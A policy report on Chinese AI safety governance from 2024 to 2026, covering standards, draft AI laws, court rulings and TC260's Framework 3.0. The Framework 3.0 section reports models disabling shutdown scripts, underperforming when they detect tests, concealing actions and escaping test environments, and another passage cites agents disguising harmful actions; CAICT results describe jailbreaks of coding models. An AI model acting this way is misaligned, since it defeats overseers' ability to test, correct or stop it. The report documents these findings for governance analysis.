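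The draft national standard left out TC260's 2024 advice to watch for long-term risks such as deceptive systems and weapons misuse, and the final version also omits it. Concordia AI notes that the standards still concentrate on the same 31 risks as the 2024 document. The new requirements include testing in every language a service supports and equivalent content controls for models that run on a user's own device. The required share of safety examples in human-labelled training data fell from 30% to 3%, with a new minimum of 200 examples for each risk.

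Regulators may have been addressing the risks in order. In January 2025, TC260 published a draft plan covering 24 current and future standards and proposing work on loss of control, alignment and the safety of AI agents. Still, at the end of 2025, the texts that dealt with catastrophic risks were not binding, and the standards companies had to meet before launch did not cover those risks.

### How urgent is loss of control?

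Some experts wanted the government to take responsibility for extreme risks now. Lu Chuanying, an international relations scholar at Tongji University, argued in a party-run journal in February 2025 that existential risk and irreversible harm to society belong on the national security agenda. Lu also proposed an institution to coordinate safety work among the government, companies and researchers. Treating these risks as national security matters could have legal consequences, because China's licensing law allows licensing of activities that directly affect national security.

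That November, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University co-led a report for the World Internet Conference. They warned of dangers to "even human survival" and proposed international emergency procedures, coordinated through the United Nations, for suspending risky experiments and halting a model's deployment. The CAC organises the conference, so its officials probably saw the proposal. But the official accounts of the main sessions did not address AI safety, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*.

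Zhou Bowen, director of Shanghai AI Lab, proposed a "45-degree law", which holds that safety should improve in proportion to capability, as in a graph where both rise equally. In July 2025 the lab and Concordia AI published a framework for developers, with warning signs and red lines for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons, deception and self-replication. A companion report tested 18 leading models against them. The framework comes closer to a usable safety test before release than any official text of the period, but developers do not have to follow it.

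CAICT, a founding member of the Association, was less concerned about loss of control. Its report of 24 November 2025 ranks risks by severity of harm, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It gives loss of control of a highly general AI a medium-to-low priority, rating the possible harm as very severe but the near-term likelihood and technological maturity as low. For this risk it recommends long-term monitoring and technical preparation. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries rank higher, at medium, because the report rates them as likely, though less severe.

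This is a reasonable way to allocate inspectors among existing problems, but it is less suited to irreversible harms, because preparation for them has to begin while they still look unlikely. Treating technological immaturity as a reason for low priority makes a late start more probable. The evidence for the likelihood estimate also seems thin. CAICT's safety benchmark had covered power-seeking by models in April 2024, but its update for early 2025 reported only on hallucination, meaning false output presented as fact, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. The ranking is still some evidence of official thinking, since the report's four authors came from CAICT, an industry alliance, and the industry and public security ministries.

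CAICT found more immediate danger in AI that writes software. It tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI (formerly Zhipu), and rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as controllable. Non-experts who described what they wanted in ordinary language got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of outputs could cause real harm without modification. The models rejected fewer than 40% of requests that used advanced techniques to bypass their safeguards, and resisted 53.7% of requests to rewrite existing code for malicious purposes.

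These results show that the safeguards were weak, but not how many of the attacks would have succeeded against a well-defended network. They also strengthen the case for testing before release, because all 15 models were open-source and could not be recalled once released.

Chinese rules largely exempt open-source releases. In October 2025 Zhu Yue, a legal scholar at Tongji University, and colleagues published an article in *Science* that describes China's approach as a system of six pillars. Xinhua's *China's emerging AI regulation fosters open, safe AI future* (2025) reports that its features include exemptions for research and open-source models, so a developer can publish a model on a platform such as GitHub without filing it. Other pillars are specialised internet courts for disputes over new technology and the staged introduction of products such as driverless cars, which undergo road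 tests before a full launch. China was also exploring mandatory ethics review for some high-risk activities.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the system has encouraged open-source innovation while keeping safety risks under control. CAICT's results, published a month later, make it hard to accept that the risks from coding models are under control. The group also had a stake in the system, since it included Zhou Hui, Zhang Linghan, and employees of Alibaba and DeepSeek. But Concordia AI notes that they acknowledged "extreme risks" from the misuse of open-source models, recommended "a more cautious approach" to frontier models, and asked developers for better evidence of safety. They also wanted simpler and more consistent rules, possibly through a single AI law.

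Zhou Hui went further in a separate essay late in 2025, rejecting the idea that China could develop AI first and regulate it later. Zhou called for a comprehensive law covering AI systems from design to retirement, followed by a legal "safety valve" that would let the State Council, under strict conditions, suspend the development or deployment of specific high-risk AI. The State Council had used the same metaphor in its 2017 opinion on new industries, so the proposal has some precedent in "inclusive and prudent" regulation. But such a power works only if officials learn of a danger in time, and no existing rule required developers to give them the information they would need about a model still in development. Zhou conceded that Chinese legal scholars had not agreed on whether the country needed a comprehensive AI law.

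## The AI law returns to the agenda, 2026

Chinese legal scholars still disagreed about a comprehensive AI law at the start of 2026, and state media published opponents' views. Two articles in April argued that "conditions are not ripe" for a unified law and that passing one was "not advisable", because a systematic law would be too rigid for a fast-moving technology. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) covers both articles and a wave of academic writing on what the law might contain. A month later, the government promised to speed up work on the law.

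### A short law from Nanjing

On 9 April scholars at Nanjing University released the third expert draft, after those from CASS and CUPL. They called it a "basic law" and kept it to 13 pages, while the other two run to about 30 each. Its lead author, Chen Kun, had argued in 2025 for four parallel statutes: a basic law and separate laws on risk regulation, innovation and the public sector's use of AI. The Nanjing draft would be the basic law, and it leaves most details to lower-ranking rules.

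Article 25 would ban AI uses that harm national security, support terrorism, seriously violate human dignity, manipulate minors, or involve unlawful discrimination or surveillance on a large scale. Article 26 defines high-risk activities to include anything that affects life, safety, major property or fundamental rights, and uses in fields such as the courts, healthcare, finance and critical infrastructure. It also covers systems that could cause systemic risk through capabilities such as mass dissemination, automated decision-making or "social mobilization". Concordia AI's list of these capabilities does not include the ability to help someone build a weapon.

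The draft's brevity creates a legal problem for supporters of stricter oversight. Ministries cannot create licences, so a basic law that left the details to them would itself have to establish a licence for releasing a model. Otherwise, regulators would have to wait for Chen's separate law on risk before they could require one.

The two older drafting groups were paying more attention to extreme risks. In an outline of version 4.0 of its draft, the CASS group proposed that developers of foundation models monitor and assess risks throughout a system's life and take technical measures against catastrophic loss of control. The same duties would apply to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The CUPL scholars wrote that as AI advances, its risks shift from "localized and controllable" to "systemic and extreme". Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* (2026) notes that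 many of CUPL's guest experts also helped write the CASS draft. Because the CASS group had published only an outline, it was still unclear whether a bad assessment would stop a release.

### What the government promised

On 11 May the State Council committed to accelerating "comprehensive" legislation for the healthy development of AI. Its 2025 plan had not used the word "comprehensive" or promised to move quickly. The NPC Standing Committee's own plan, published the same day, again listed AI only as a preparatory project. The State Council also promised narrower laws on data, computing power, algorithms and supply chains, so Zhang Linghan's method of many small laws continued alongside the comprehensive one.

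Zhi Zhenfeng, a researcher at the CASS law institute, defended the gradual route in an interview for Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026). Zhi argued that because industries use AI so differently, sector rules can be more precise, while a law covering everything may end up as a set of empty principles. Zhi would delay a unified law until legislators had learned from court cases and local experiments and understood how AI develops, how industry uses it, and how the existing rules work in practice. In the meantime, Zhi said, lawmakers should put innovation first and apply inclusive and prudent supervision, including regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials that leave companies room to make and correct mistakes.

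Zhi's conditions are hard to apply, because legislators may never feel they understand a technology that keeps changing. But Zhi, a defender of "inclusive and prudent" regulation, also proposed moving algorithm filing, transparency duties and safety assessments from ministry rules into higher-ranking law when the time is right. Critics of that approach also want this change, which could free oversight before release from the legal limits on ministry rules.

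Dai Xin, deputy dean of Peking University's law school, told the newspaper that the law should concentrate on a framework. It would direct the whole industry's attention to key social values and rights, and set out who decides which questions and by what procedure. Dai wanted a minimum safety standard, room for trial and error, clear routes to compliance, and social protections that would keep the public's trust. Such a framework could support strict or lenient oversight, depending on whether it gave anyone the power to stop a release.

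The strongest official statements came from the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency. On 31 July its spokesman, Jiang Yi, promised to speed up work on an "AI law", according to Securities Times' *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* (2026). On 3 November another official, Wang Ruomeng, promised faster progress on "basic" and comprehensive legislation, along with safety standards and ethical norms covering the whole life of an AI system. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted that China still had no national statute devoted to AI.

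Neither statement included a date or a list of duties for developers. The agency's main job is economic development, and Jiang made the July promise after praising Chinese open-source models with around a trillion parameters and the more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese models worldwide. A law the agency helps shape will probably contain a good deal of industrial promotion.

### Binding rules pull both ways

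While the AI law remained a plan, ministries and courts issued rules that took effect without it. On 2 April the industry ministry and nine other bodies finalised measures on AI ethics review. Universities, research institutes and companies must set up ethics committees to review projects before they proceed. The final measures dropped an earlier draft's qualification that committees were required only "where conditions permit". Institutions may hire an outside service centre to do the review. Certain high-risk projects need a second review by experts, and the same centre may not carry out both reviews for one project.

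This duty applies earlier than the CAC's filing procedure and covers research, which the Interim Measures exclude. However, a company's own committee can conduct the first review, and Concordia AI expects the duty's effect to depend on details that had not yet been written. Two standards bodies planned to write some of these details, including methods for assessing risk and the skills reviewers need.

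The rules on AI companions that the CAC and four other agencies issued on 10 April are easier for industry and stricter for children than the December 2025 draft. The draft covered all "human-like" AI. The final rules, in force since 15 July, cover only services that offer continuous emotional interaction, and exempt tools such as tutoring bots. The draft would have required a human to take over the conversation in high-risk situations, such as when a user was considering suicide. The final rules instead require providers to take "necessary intervention measures" and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

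For minors, the regulators replaced the single protected mode with several for different ages and required parental consent for users under 14. They also banned virtual partners and virtual family members for all minors. The CAC had softened its generative AI rules in much the same way in 2023, but this time it also tightened the duties that protect minors from a harm officials already recognised.

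On 7 September the Supreme People's Court issued an opinion on how judges should handle AI disputes. Shen Weixing, a law professor at Tsinghua University, explained it in a state television interview, 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026). A company is generally liable for harm only if it was at fault. Developers of open-source AI can avoid liability because they give their work away and cannot control what others do with it. Shen said the biggest worry during drafting had been that rules would obstruct innovation.

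The opinion allows courts to issue an injunction against an AI use that is violating, or is about to violate, someone's personal rights, for example by copying their face or voice. This helps an identifiable victim, but it works poorly against a model whose possible victims nobody can name in advance. The exemption for open source is based on the fact that a developer loses control of a model once it is public, which is also what most worries supporters of early checks.

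Fault-based liability could still encourage testing if courts treated a failure to test as carelessness. In *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (2026), an article in the state prosecutors' newspaper Procuratorial Daily, the lawyer Zeng Lin observed that judges can use the Interim Measures to decide how much care a provider owed. Zeng was discussing copyright, but if judges treated technical safety guidance the same way, it would carry some legal weight even without an AI law.

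### AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the most detailed guidance of the year, was released on 14 September, a week after the court's opinion. It follows the 2024 and 2025 versions. Two research bodies, including a technical centre of the CAC, helped draft it under the CAC's direction, according to the official release notice, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

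TC260's first principle is to be "inclusive and prudent to ensure safety". It recommends tolerance towards AI research and use, sandboxes, and room to correct mistakes, but prompt action against risks to public rights, national security or human survival. Under the fifth principle, "preventing loss of control", TC260 calls for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response that keep AI under human control at all times. TC260 makes innovation its top priority and also wants work on shared norms for catastrophic risks. It does not explain which aim should prevail when a developer wants to release a model whose dangers are uncertain.

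TC260 is unusually direct about self-improving AI. In the preface, it describes a trend of self-acceleration, in which models learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves, and warns that the technology's speed and direction may exceed human foresight and control. The preface presents this as a reason for vigilance but sets no capability level at which a developer should stop.

The section on risks gives examples from industry reports. Some models changed or disabled the shutdown script and kept working after a user ordered them to shut down. Others detected that they were being tested and performed worse on purpose or concealed what they had done. Some broke out of their test environment and into real outside systems to get a better score. TC260 concludes that such behaviour threatens the validity of safety evaluations.

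This is a problem for both sides of the Chinese dispute. If a model can hide its abilities, a safety test before release is less useful, and if it can also hide what it does after release, waiting for harm is more dangerous. Fudan University research summarised by Concordia AI found that weaker agents caused harm through incompetence, while stronger ones disguised harmful actions as legitimate. A serious testing rule would therefore have to cover how regulators check the tests, as well as whether companies run them.

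Companies should build safety into every stage of a product, from design and development to launch, operation and withdrawal, according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state media report on the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0. Li Yangchun, whose institute helped draft the framework, described a system in which companies assess themselves, outside bodies verify the results, and regulators review some cases and make spot checks. Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's technical centre acknowledged that regular professional testing was still lacking for contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components, and the strength of a model's safeguards.

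Like version 2.0, which the Carnegie Endowment called non-binding, version 3.0 is guidance from a standards committee and does not bind developers. A company could ignore it and still release a model, as long as it met any CAC filing requirements that applied.

The framework also keeps the broad meaning of *anquan*. TC260's list of risks includes both models that deceive their testers and foreign export controls that cut off chips and software. TC260 also warns that users can remove the safeguards from open-source models and that developers cannot repair every copy. The Supreme People's Court had just treated this same lack of control as a reason to excuse developers.

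This guidance is most likely to lead to real duties through standards. In March, TC260 set up a working group on AI safety under Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, who asked the group to anticipate frontier risks. TC260's six priorities for 2026 included agent safety, safeguards, and the grading of AI applications. None specifically covered testing whether models would help with weapons.

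In February, CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, had gone further by adding deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark, whose published results in 2025 had a narrower focus. But Concordia AI found that the tests announced for the first half of 2026 covered only some of the added subjects.

### Too many procedures, or too few

Two proposals in October show that Chinese lawyers disagreed about the existing checks before launch. Four institutes connected with Zhejiang University published one of them, another expert draft of an AI law. Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026) reports that the draft responds to companies' complaints about duplicated compliance work, too many procedures before launch, and heavy burdens on small firms. Scholars told Caixin that the draft also protects users through specific rules. Caixin highlights the problems of training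 on illustrators' work without permission, mistakes by language models, and the difficulty of gathering evidence about faked videos.

The complaints are plausible, because a Chinese developer may need a safety assessment, an algorithm filing, a generative AI filing and now an ethics review. But a developer can go through all four without having to test a model for dangerous capabilities, so the complaints don't show that China requires too much of that testing. A law could merge the overlapping filings and add one dangerous-capability test for the most capable models, which would reduce the burden on most companies.

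Procuratorial Daily argued for earlier intervention, describing an emerging view among scholars that China should set rules in advance instead of dealing with problems after they occur, but should not try to cover everything in one law. Several experts cited the Collingridge dilemma, a familiar problem in regulating technology. Early on, officials can easily change a technology's course but know little about its dangers. By the time they understand the dangers, the technology has spread and is hard to change.

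Xiong Xiaobiao of Sun Yat-sen University named "inclusive and prudent" regulation as a core principle and, in the same interview, called for earlier oversight, with risk assessment and technical protection before harm occurs. Others disagreed about the legal form regulation should take. Li Xueyao of Shanghai Jiao Tong University preferred to amend existing laws repeatedly, and Liu Yanhong of CUPL rejected both a single unified law and a scattered set of rules. Li Shiliang, a member of the national legislature, thought a comprehensive law would be necessary in the long run.

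Local legislatures were already combining the two approaches. Jiangsu province and cities including Nanjing, Suzhou, Wuxi and Xiamen had given their AI bills a first reading, and Guangzhou's was approaching its third. All are framed as promoting the industry. According to Liaowang's *AI立法地方探路* (2026), they keep the framework that Shenzhen and Shanghai adopted in 2022, which requires assessment beforehand for high-risk applications, and disclosure in advance and control afterwards for others. The Nanjing and Hangzhou drafts add limited trials for new products whose risks are uncertain. These bills grade risk mainly by how people use AI, so they offer little guidance on a general-purpose model whose capabilities make it dangerous.

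### Rising measured risk and the leadership's response

Concordia AI tried to supply some of the missing evidence about capabilities. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which began with a report on the third quarter of 2025, tracks models from 15 leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. It covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control, according to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*. The platform is meant to apply the same tests to all the models over time, because developers' own assessments are hard to compare and one-off outside tests cannot show a trend.

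For the first quarter of 2026, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse had improved while safety against loss of control had stagnated. It launched a second version of the platform on 19 July, and in August reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold, according to its newsletter, AI Safety in China. The indices depend on which tests their designers choose and how they weight them, so a severalfold rise does not mean that a catastrophe became several times as likely. No rule in China requires a developer to delay releasing a model that crosses such a threshold.

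On 14 July, Concordia AI published the 2026 edition of its report on the state of AI safety in China. Concordia's separate database of Chinese technical safety research held more than 700 papers from April 2023 to November 2025, about 22 a month. The 2024 edition of the report counted nearly 15 a month. The two counts may use different criteria, but they suggest that China has a growing pool of people who could design and check pre-release tests of AI models.

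Some companies took safety measures without waiting for a rule. AI Safety in China reported that ByteDance had created a new safety department and that Z.AI had released its GLM-5.3 model in stages. A staged release gives a developer time to find problems before everyone has access, but a company under commercial pressure can abandon the practice at any time.

Xi Jinping attended the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai for the first time in July, which raised the subject's political standing. On a visit to Washington in September, he said that "AI must be kept under human control", but neither government agreed to slow down AI development (Lee, 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*).

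Earlier that month Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had proposed a coordinated "worldwide pacing of the frontier". China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering". Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, said in The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) that Beijing was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms. The refusal doesn't rule out domestic safety rules, and TC260 released its framework the same month. But it makes a Chinese rule less likely if officials think the rule would hold back Chinese developers while American ones continue.

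In mid-November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, warned of an "intelligence explosion" in which AI might adopt unintended aims and endanger humanity's existence. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment considered this the strongest warning of existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese publication. The article did not call for slower development, and some readers took it as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy.
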